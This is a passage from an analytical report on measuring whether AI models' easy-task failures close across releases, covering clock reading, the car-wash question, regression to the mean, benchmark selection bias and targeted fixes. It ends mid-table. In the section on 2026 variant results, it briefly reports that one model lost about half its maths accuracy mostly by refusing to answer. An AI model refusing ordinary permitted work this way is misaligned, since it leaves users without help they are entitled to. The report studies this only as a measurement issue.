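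Changes in speed are hard to detect with small cohorts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 70% in the share of failures closed, a tester needs about 160 failures in each cohort. The cohorts also have to be compared after the same number of releases, so it would be wrong to compare the 2026 cohort after three releases with the 2028 cohort after one.

The first cohort may close slowly because it will include old weaknesses that nobody had looked for before, and the longer a weakness lasts, the more likely it is to still be there when the search begins. Once searchers have recorded these long-lasting weaknesses, the next cohort will contain fewer of them and seem to close faster, even if developers fix failures no faster than before. Testers can reduce this bias by running every newly found failure on the previous release, which lets them compare failures that are new to the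 release separately from inherited ones.

### Counting letters

The best-known question of this kind is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In December 2024 most language models answered 2, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 3 after about 22 seconds.

Models also miscounted letters in words other than "strawberry". *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested a range of models on many words and found that most couldn't count correctly when letters appeared more than twice. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) set four such tasks, including counting the distinct letters in a word, and found that models did hardly any better on them than on harder tests of knowledge and maths.

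*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still failed on slight variations. Gemini failed when the word was given an extra r and a stray parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. These examples came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't give a failure rate. There is no measured human score either, though probably few literate adults would fail.

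### Line crossings and other simple shapes

Toner's example of 2024 models that couldn't tell whether two lines crossed once or twice matches a task in BlindTest, a test from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). BlindTest has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as saying whether two circles overlap, which letter of a word has a ring around it, or how many squares sit inside one another. In the line task, each picture shows two lines with one bend each, and the model has to say whether they meet zero, one or two times. Of the four leading models tested, GPT-4o was right 41.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%, while guessing gives 33%. The four models averaged 58% over all the tasks.

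The paper compares these scores with an "expected" human accuracy of 100%, which is an assumption. It's probably close to the truth for most of the pictures, but some of the circles are only a twentieth of their diameter apart.

Most models did better when the shapes or letters were further apart, and some came close to 100% accuracy. A retest using pictures with slightly wider spacing could therefore make the failure look fixed even if models still failed on the original pictures.

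Few later results are available. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists April 2026 scores of 61.9 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Both are small models, and a score for a leading 2026 model is missing. One BlindTest task, following coloured paths on a subway map, resembles the rope-following task that Fable 5 failed in July 2026, but the pictures are different, so Fable 5's result doesn't count as a retest.

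### Reading clocks

The failure to read clocks has the best series of scores. *Lost in Time*, a University of Edinburgh preprint, reported it in February 2025 from a deliberately small set of images. The models read the clocks correctly about 25% of the time, according to Al-Sibai's *You'll Laugh at This Simple Task AI Still Can't Do*.

That September, Alek Safar released ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 specially drawn clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that he tested 11 models and five people. The table gives the best model's score at four points since then.

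| Date | Best model | Model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The January score comes from GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), which rounds the human score to 91%. The exact human figure comes from an undated copy of the ClockBench leaderboard. The April scores are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Agarwal's *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (2026) names the model but gives its score as 50.6%. The latest row comes second-hand from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

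The gap between the best model and people in clock reading fell from 76 percentage points to 24 in a year. Illingworth writes that the gap "shut" once somebody made clock reading a benchmark, because anyone can generate as many labelled clocks as they like. That explanation is plausible, but he gives no evidence that developers trained on clocks. The gap also hasn't closed, since the best model still misreads a third of the clocks.

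Some of the change in scores has causes other than better models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch and 18.9% on the later leaderboard, which could be chance or a change in the test. Settings matter here too. On the later leaderboard, GPT-5 High scored only 11.1%, unexpectedly below GPT-5 Chat's 32.8%, even though it reasons for longer. Measuring OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 High to GPT-5.4 High would therefore show a far larger gain than starting from GPT-5 Chat.

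Combining results from different tests into one trend would be worse. The Decoder mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on reading dashboards, including clocks and gauges. Placing that figure before Edinburgh's 25% and ClockBench's 13.3% would make models seem to be getting worse at telling the time, but ClockBench was a much harder test than the dashboards.

Guessing can also look like skill. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of photographs of real clocks, whatever time they showed. Clocks in product photos often show that time, as GoogleWatchBlog notes. A tester should leave 10:10 out of the variants.

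### The car-wash question

All four chat assistants in the social media post that popularized the car-wash question wrongly recommended walking. Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one gateway, then asked 53 of them the same question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 recommended walking. When Opper asked each model ten more times, 5 were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right.

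The single run was representative of the group, since 21% of models were right then and 20% of answers were right over the 530 later runs, but it was a poor guide to individual models. Of the 11 models that passed, only 5 were right in all ten later runs, and Perplexity's Sonar was never right again. Even Sonar's original pass relied on a bad reason, that walkers burn calories and producing food causes pollution.

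Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. They saw two buttons and no context, so some may have tapped without thinking. Even so, a cohort limited to questions that at least 90% of people answer correctly would have to leave this one out.

OpenAI's models show how a failure can seem to return. In ten runs each, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were never right, GPT-5 was right seven times, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. GPT-5 still failed three times, so with a threshold of 10% it had not closed the failure. But a tester who ran each model once would probably have recorded a closure with GPT-5 and a relapse with GPT-5.1. Opper used each developer's default settings, so a changed default may explain the drop.

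Whether a failure looks closed can also depend on the surrounding prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong in all 20 trials, but answered correctly in 85% of trials when told to set out the situation, task, action and result first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same kind of instruction on Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials with the instruction alone, but in only 0 to 30% of trials with the instruction inside a longer prompt from a commercial product.

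Li and colleagues turned the question into a broader test. Some of its problems require an object to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on these problems, compared with 82% to 93% on other kinds of hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, yet it correctly answered "drive" to a rewording of the original question in Opper's *I have a car I need to wash*.

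On their paired test, CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It chose the right action in every trial where a hidden requirement applied, but when a small edit removed the requirement, it still acted as if the requirement were there in 18% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. A tester who checked only the original kind of question would have called the failure closed and missed the overcorrection.

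R&D World reports that an earlier version of this preprint found the distance outweighed the goal of washing the car by a factor of 8.7 to 38. The current version alters the prompt in a different way, gets a factor of 1.2 to 19, and treats the comparison as qualitative.

Later polls suggest that the failure is still common, but they are undated and cover different models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, walking won by 22 votes to 12. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which replaced metres with yards, walking took 31 of 48 votes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) still gives examples of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk. In another poll by Opper, Sonar Pro cited the "AI car wash test" in its answer, so the original wording is no longer much use for testing a model that can look up the solution.

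### What striking cases can show

| Failure | Reported | Human score | First scores | Latest found | Failure rate below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | By 2024 | None found | Most models wrong | Original right, variants wrong (November 2025) | Perhaps, on the original only |
| Line crossings | July 2024 | 100% assumed | 42–75% | None for a leading model | Unknown |
| Reading clocks | February 2025 | About 90% of clocks, five people | About 25%; 13.3% on ClockBench | 66.7% (September 2026) | No |
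| Car-wash question | February 2026 | 71.5% of 10,000 people | 11 of 53 models right | 12 of 35 models right (undated) | Perhaps, for a few models |

A single case can refute a general claim. Clock reading was still a problem 19 months after the Edinburgh preprint, so easy-task failures don't always close within a release or two. But the best ClockBench score rose fivefold in a year, so a bad failure can become less severe. Success on one task also doesn't imply success on another. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten, but Agarwal reports that it ranked lowest on ClockBench.

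People remember these cases because they were striking, so they can't show how fast easy-task failures usually close. Developers have more reason to fix a famous failure, so it may close sooner than most. But a failure that disappears within a month may never become famous, which would leave the slow ones in the record. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The histories also can't show whether these failures are becoming rarer, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent looking for them in 2024 or 2026, or how many other tasks they tried that the models got right. Four well-known cases in about two years could result from failures becoming rarer while more people look for them, or from failures staying as common as before.

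### Projects that come close to a cohort study

Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* introduces SIMPLE, a set of 225 easy questions, to test whether jaggedness will grow or shrink as models improve. One question is the river-crossing puzzle with a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn, altered so that the boat can carry all three at once. Two reasoning models still gave the usual seven-step solution. Salesforce ran older and newer models on the set and found that reasoning models improved the score by about 30%, though it also thinks progress on hard problems is outpacing progress on simple ones.

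SIMPLE is useful because it has been run on several generations of models, but it isn't a failure cohort. Salesforce reports only overall scores, so readers can't see which failures closed or came back. The questions are public, and Salesforce estimated how easy they are. It expects at least 10% of high schoolers to solve each one, which is a very low bar for an easy question, although it says most are easier than that.

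None of the other projects described here is a proper cohort study either. ClockBench comes closest on repeated testing, but it follows one skill and doesn't record when each clock was first read correctly. Someone may have run a proper study, perhaps inside an AI company, that hasn't come up in the public debate.

CORE-100 has more of the needed features than the others. Li and colleagues set the rule for including scenarios before querying any model, had five people judge every version of each scenario, and kept 100 of 141 candidates. Before testing, they recorded a hash of the scenarios, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. They ran each version seven times. They had to loosen one requirement because their original standard for natural wording would have excluded every scenario that passed the other checks. A small pilot would catch that kind of problem.

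A tester could turn CORE-100 into a cohort by picking out the scenarios that particular models failed, checking them with more people, writing new sealed variants and retesting at each release. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a July test of models that handle images as well as text, could supply visual failures for the same purpose. To find out whether later cohorts are smaller, the tester would have to repeat the whole search a year later with the same rule and number of hours.

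## Correcting for selection and regression to the mean

A model retested on items it failed once usually does better, even if it hasn't changed, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Some of the original failures are *steady failures*, on items the model usually gets wrong, and others are *chance slips*, on items it usually gets right. Most chance slips disappear on the retest, so the failure rate falls. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of items picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one next time.

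### A worked example

Suppose a test has 10,000 items. A model has a true failure rate of 60% on 500 of them, its real gaps, and 3% on the other 9,500. Searchers try each item once and list every failure. They should expect

500 × 0.60 + 9,500 × 0.03 = 300 + 285 = 585 failures.

Nearly half of the items on the list, 285, are chance slips. If the searchers retest the same model on all 585 items, it should fail 300 × 0.60 + 285 × 0.03 ≈ 189 of them, or 32%. If they had instead retested with a new model that had the same failure rates, they could have reported that it fixed two-thirds of the old model's failures.

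The 9,415 items that the model passed the first time include 200 real gaps, and the model should fail about 396 of the 9,415 on the retest. These new failures bring the total back to 585, so the overall score hardly changes between runs, although two-thirds of the individual failures are different.

A stricter entry rule removes the chance slips:

| Entry rule | Real gaps listed | Chance slips listed | Failure rate on retest |
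|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the only attempt | 300 | 285 | 32% |
| Fails 2 of 2 | 180 | 9 | 57% |
| Fails 4 of 4 | 65 | 0 | 60% |
| Fails at least 3 of 4 | 238 | 1 | 60% |

Requiring four failures out of four selects almost only real gaps, but it finds just 65 of the 500. It also takes fewer attempts, about 10,900 instead of 40,000, because the tester can stop trying an item as soon as the model passes it. Accepting three failures out of four takes more attempts but finds 238 real gaps and includes only about one chance slip.

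The baseline for the next model has to be the old model's 60% failure rate on the retest. If the next model fails 30% of the 65 items, it has halved that rate. The same result would look like a 70% cut if the baseline were the original test, where the old model failed 100% of these items because they were selected for its failures.

The tester has to measure this baseline with fresh attempts, because real gaps won't all have the same failure rate. Suppose half of them have a failure rate of 30% and half a rate of 90%, which still averages 60%. Almost all the gaps selected by the four-out-of-four rule would then come from the worse half, and their failure rate on the retest would be 89%.

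### How much real models vary

Current models often fail by chance, but how often depends on the kind of failure. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models the same questions about cause and effect three times. When a model made a serious numerical error on a question at least once, it failed that question in all three runs 52% of the time. The figure was 36% for wrong answers to questions with a fixed set of answers and 8% for breakdowns in using the software tools. A tester who lists tool breakdowns after one attempt should therefore expect most of them to disappear on a retest, even if the model has not improved.

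The mix of chance slips and consistent failures also differs between models. In three runs on 97 of the harder questions, GPT-6 Astra failed 13 at least once and 5 every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41 at least once and 26 every time. The same entry rule would therefore give the two models lists with different shares of chance slips, so each needs its own baseline.

Scores vary between runs even when the settings are fixed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Over ten full runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most probable next word. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests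 still cause small differences, which can lead an agent to a different solution.

Average scores can be much steadier than this. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that almost 90% of its models' benchmark results varied by less than 1 point over three runs. But results on individual items can vary even when the average is steady, as the worked example shows. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), 28% of model-task pairs in scientific coding had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. The least steady results in *Jais 3* tended to come from small test sets, with 100 or 180 questions, and many failure lists are smaller than that.

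### Separating selection from measurement

The basic remedy is to choose the failures with one set of runs and measure them with another. Zhang and Long (2026) did this in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, a reanalysis of SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without folders of written instructions. The instructions helped on average but seemed to hurt on some tasks. For each pairing of an agent with a task, Zhang and Long set aside one run with instructions and one without, then used the remaining runs to pick the pairings with an apparent loss. The average loss was 56.2 points in the runs used for picking, but only 9.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8) in the runs set aside.

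So some of the harm was probably real, but most of the apparent loss came from selection. Zhang and Long warn against treating 9.9/56.2 as the share of harm that was real, because the selected group mixes different kinds of effect.

They also tested rules for deciding when to withhold the instructions, and three seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 points. To check this result, they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used instructions, which removed any real effect. The same rules then seemed to raise scores by 4.5 to 6.5 points. A tester comparing two models can likewise shuffle which attempts belong to which model and repeat every step, including the selection, to see how much apparent improvement the method produces by itself.

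The tester should retest the old model on the same day as they test the new one, with the same settings. Otherwise a change in the service or the marking could look like a change in the model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) did something similar for two versions of a test, starting both together and running the items in the same order. If a developer is about to retire a model, the tester should collect the baseline attempts first, though later changes in the testing setup will then be harder to rule out.

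When there are too many items to retest them all many times, a *shrinkage estimate* can show which deserve more attempts. It moves an item's measured failure rate towards the average for all items, and moves it further when there are fewer attempts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses a formula from animal breeding to estimate the true gains of candidate improvements. Applied to failure rates, it becomes

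expected true rate = average + h² × (measured rate − average).

Here h² is the share of the variation in measured failure rates that comes from real differences between items. The correlation between two runs of the same model over all the items estimates it. In the worked example, the average failure rate is 5.85% and h² is 0.28 for a single attempt. An item that the model failed on its only attempt therefore has an expected true failure rate of 5.85% + 0.28 × 94.15% ≈ 32%, which matches the retest.

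*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that shrinkage also gave consistently more precise estimates of a model's performance on small groups of questions. But *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such estimates often reduce noise by introducing some bias. In a test of jaggedness, that bias can hide an isolated gap by pulling it towards the average for its neighbours. It is safer to use shrinkage to choose items and fresh attempts for the final measurement.

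### Items chosen against one model

A fresh baseline removes the failures that were due to chance, but it leaves another bias. Items picked because one model fails them put that model at an unfair disadvantage when it is compared with others.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this with 18 language models. They filtered four test sets with one model at a time, keeping the items that simple classifiers built on that model tended to get wrong. The remaining items were harder for nearly all the models, especially the one used as the filter. All but the weakest models fell several places in the rankings when they were used as the filter.

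The same bias favours a successor with different weaknesses. Suppose the next model also has 500 real gaps among the 10,000 items, but shares only 200 of them with the old model. On the old model's 500 gaps, the old model fails 60% of the time and the new one 26% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 3%). The 34-point fall is real for those items, but the new model has as many gaps overall as the old one.

A control set of items that the old model reliably passed will reveal the replacement. On the other 9,500 items, the failure rate rises from 3% for the old model to 4.8% for the new one, which adds about as many failures as disappeared from the gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the tester needs about 1,800 control items if each model tries each item once. The tester can also list the new model's steady failures and run the old model on them. If each model does much better on the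 other's list of failures, the gaps have moved.

Giving each model its own list creates another problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that larger models make rarer, harder mistakes, so comparing models on their own mistakes mixes up their abilities with the difficulty of the items. Later failure cohorts may therefore close more slowly just because the failures left to find are harder. The paper avoids this problem by generating errors with a fixed rule and giving every model the same items.

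Another remedy is to build a second set of test items without using the tested models' errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, first collected 245 items that at least one of its seven graders got wrong. Because that set was biased against those graders, the study added 139 items, which it made harder by adding small flaws to the better answers and extra true statements to the worse ones.

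### Absurd failures, dropped items and wrong answer keys

Failures that spread on social media are a poor sample for judging which weaknesses are most common, because people share the absurd ones. They are more likely to share advice to walk to a car wash, which is funny, than a wrong total in a spreadsheet, even if the wrong total happens far more often.

Test makers introduce a different bias when they drop the items that models solve. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* tested groups of engineering problems on Anthropic's Sonnet 5, kept four groups that it mostly failed and dropped one that it solved. The final scores came from new items, so this is a sensible way to make a hard test. But if test makers repeat this selection for every model release, their test will always seem to show large gaps. If the best model solves 60 of a test's 100 items and the test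 makers drop those 60, its score falls from 60% to zero even though the model hasn't changed.

Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because a model that answers those items correctly is still marked wrong. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 keys are wrong. If a model gets 200 of the other items wrong, the bad keys cause about 9% of its recorded failures. Once the model improves and gets only 20 of the others wrong, the bad keys cause half. The remaining failures can then be wrongly taken as evidence that the model's uneven capabilities are lasting.

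OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an extreme case. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Three experts had checked each problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark. Success on a flawed problem can also mislead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen material about them in training.

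Very hard questions have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight models on the original exam and a revised version, and their accuracy averaged 7 to 10 points higher on the revised one.

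Testers can start by checking the items that almost every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed each multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam. But checking only failures can raise scores and not lower them, so the tester should also check a sample of passes, where a wrong key may have rewarded a wrong answer. Some items can't be repaired, such as the questions *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found with duplicate options or no stable best answer.

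Easy tasks are better protected against wrong answer keys if the tester has measured people on each item. If an item is kept only when at least 45 out of 50 people give the answer in the key, a wrong key gets through only if nearly all of them make the same mistake.

### Why published successes look too stable

A list of successes has the opposite bias. It includes lucky successes as well as dependable ones, so the model will usually do worse on a retest. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one coding agent solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. If it solved a problem once, it therefore had about a 45% chance of solving it on all of the next four attempts.

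Zhang and Long found that selecting cases by their scores can make a harmless change look harmful. They selected pairings in which the agent had succeeded at least 80% of the time without instructions. Adding instructions seemed to lower scores by 16.1 points in the runs used for the selection. In the runs they had set aside, the drop was only 0.5 points, which chance could easily explain.

This matters for claims about jaggedness because people often compare a model's most impressive successes with its worst failures. A tester who collects both and retests them a year later will tend to find them closer together even if the model is exactly the same. (For some purposes one success is enough. Nobody needs Fable 5 to find its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture twice.)

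### How large a fall counts as evidence

A fall in failures should first be larger than the differences between runs of the same model. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in pictures, requires a gap between two single runs of at least

1.96 × σ × √2,

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's score from run to run. Pooled over all the models and conditions in the test, σ was 0.70 points, which makes the required gap about 1.9 points. Some models need a wider margin. Kimi K3 was the noisiest in every condition, and *DecoyCount* advises against ever judging it on a single run.

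That threshold covers only what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. A claim about easy tasks in general also has to allow for data noise, the variation between samples of questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce.

Suppose each model makes 20 fresh attempts at each of the 65 steady failures from the worked example. Prediction noise alone could produce a fall of about 4 points in the average failure rate. If the change in failure rate also varies between items, with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the average change is 40/√65 ≈ 5 points. The fall must then exceed about 10 points to be distinguishable from no change in similar tasks. If the 65 items form 13 groups of five that improve or stay the same together, the standard error rises to 11 points and the threshold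 to about 22.

A fall can clear that threshold and still count against the transient view. Suppose that, before the test, the vanishing hypothesis predicts a fall of 30 points from the fresh baseline of 60%, and the fixed-gaps hypothesis predicts a fall of 5. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 5 points, a fall of 17.5 points favours neither hypothesis. A fall of 15 points is statistically significant but favours fixed gaps by about 12 to 1, while a fall of 20 points favours vanishing by the same ratio. If the items form 13 groups, the fall must be about 30 points, half the baseline, to favour vanishing that strongly.

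These predictions are invented, but the rule is general. The fall in failures supports the transient view only if it is closer to that view's prediction than to its rival's, by a margin that reflects the noise. There must also be no matching rise in failures in the control set, since turnover can produce just as large a fall on old failures.

Readers often have to judge a claim without a fresh baseline, such as a claim that a new model passes most of 20 tasks that were each recorded as a failure once. With the rates in the worked example, an unchanged model would pass about 14 of the 20 on a retest. It would pass 17 or more about 7% of the time, and 18 or more about 2%. So even 17 passes would be weak evidence that the model had improved.

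## Telling a general improvement from a targeted fix

A drop in failures too large to be chance may not settle the dispute, because the developer may have repaired only those failures. A *targeted fix* is training data, a tool or an instruction that a developer adds to repair a particular known failure. A model improved this way can pass the retest and still fail easy tasks that nobody has reported.

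### How developers patch a known failure

| Fix | What the developer does | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Added examples | Trains on the failed questions or close copies | The model does better on the originals than on new questions of the same kind |
| Synthetic data | Generates thousands of similar tasks and trains on them, as anyone could for clock faces | The model passes new tasks from the same mould but fails the same skill in another format |
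| Tool call | Lets the model use a calculator, code or a search engine | The failure returns when the tester switches the tool off |
| Hidden instruction | Adds a line to the text that the product puts before every conversation | The app passes, but the bare model fails |
| Special harness | Wraps the model in software that makes it try, check and retry | The cost per task jumps, and other kinds of task don't improve |

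These traces are only hints, since an app and a bare model can differ in other settings and one release may combine several fixes. But some are easy to see. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness the start-up Poetiq built for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's cost per task by nearly 40.

Targeted fixes are legitimate. If a developer's customers need letters counted, it makes sense to have a program count them. But a tester still has to find out whether anything else improved.

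### Fresh variants made by rule

The easiest test is to change the surface details of a known question and keep its logic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the originals than on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o but larger for some small models, such as Gemma 2 9B.

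Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that language models match patterns instead of reasoning now looks too broad. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models without treating 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after correcting for this, only 4 of those 8 changes remained significant. Still, some of the models had probably learned the original questions. Chance alone would produce only about one significant result among 20 models, and a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points.

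A rule for making variants can therefore accidentally make them easier or harder than the originals. The tester should try both sets on people, or on a model that can't have seen the originals.

Developers can also train on the rule that generates the test problems. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), a study of training methods, uses a ready-made generator of GSM-Symbolic problems. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that training focused on the logical relations in a problem raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM-Symbolic score from 52.9% to 79.6%. The model's understanding may have improved, but the score alone can't show that, so a tester should write a new rule and keep it secret.

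Random variants can also miss failures on rare cases, as a small experiment in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards but failed a board one move from solved, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had almost no easy boards to learn from, and random testing would almost never reveal the gap. Testers should add extreme cases by hand, such as the shortest version of a task or one that is already finished.

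### Variants that need a different answer

Variants like the gift-card version of the car-wash question catch a model that has only learned a habit.

GSM-Symbolic includes two sets of variants that could make a good pair. In one, an extra clause adds a step to the solution, for example by lowering the price of a phone call after 25 minutes. In the other, GSM-NoOp, the extra clause doesn't affect the answer, for example by mentioning that some of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller. A model that uses every number will fail GSM-NoOp, and one that has learned to ignore late additions will fail the first set.

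Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on GSM-NoOp. Even o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested in 2024, became significantly less accurate. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt didn't restore the leading models' accuracy.

Newer models handle irrelevant context better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that adding irrelevant context made only GPT-4o mini's performance collapse. The two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, held up. By then the kiwi problem was famous, so developers may have trained their models to handle it. Apple never released the full original set, so developers couldn't have trained on all of it unless they had private access.

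### Other formats, and no tools

A model that has learned a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. *PotARCin* (2026) takes public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and sets five tasks about each one: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed between 74% and 85% of the tasks of each kind, but it passed all five for only 47% of the puzzles. That figure would be 34% if the five results were unrelated, and close to 74% if a single grasp of the rule decided all five. The actual figure suggests some shared understanding, though random mistakes also lower it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five for 58% of the puzzles and Claude 4.6 Opus for 38%.

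A model can also reach a correct answer by using the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore examines the rules that models use to solve similar puzzles, presented as text and as pictures.

To check whether an improvement depends on a tool, the tester runs every item with and without the tool. Długosz and colleagues did something close to this by asking models to write a Python function, which a separate program then ran. The drop in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic variants disappeared for a small model, phi-2, which suggests that it had struggled with the arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. Passing only with a tool is good enough for many users, but a tester interested in general improvement should also check whether the model uses the tool on unfamiliar tasks without being told to.

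### Variant results for 2026 models

Leading models now handle many changes of wording well, but results vary by model and type of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Testers should count refusals separately so that they don't mistake caution for an inability to reason.

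*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 GSM8K questions with and without typing errors. One type of error lowered its accuracy from 97% to 82% in standard mode and from 96% to 73% in thinking mode. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the model more fragile, but with 100 questions the gap between 82% and 73% could be chance.

Altered versions of a test can also separate models that tie on the original. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models predicted what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% on the published programs. On altered versions, GPT-5.2's score fell by roughly 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's didn't fall.

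### Failures kept secret

Secret test items are the best protection against added examples. A good example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned to match GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and tested on people whether the two sets were alike. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. Other annotators solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

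Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it. But a model could memorise some answers and still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, yet it solved more than half of them.

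A test set is hard to keep secret. To test a closed model on GSM1k, the researchers had to send the questions to its developer, so they held back a few that no model ever saw. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, which means anyone testing a model today needs a new set.

Test items published after a model's training data ended can sometimes serve in place of secret ones. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. But the later problems may just be harder, so this comparison is weaker than one using a matched set.

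### Estimating how much of a gain came from targeting

A tester who keeps some items secret can estimate how much of an improvement came from targeted fixes by using *difference-in-differences*. The tester measures the fall in failures on published items and subtracts the fall on matched secret items.

Suppose a tester has confirmed steady failures in 40 kinds of task and picks 20 of them at random. For each of those 20, the tester publishes five failures and keeps five secret. For each of the other 20 kinds, the tester keeps five failures secret and doesn't mention the kind. That gives three groups of 100 items. The old model's rates come from fresh attempts. All the figures are invented.

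| Items | Old model fails | New model fails | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60% | 12% | 48 points |
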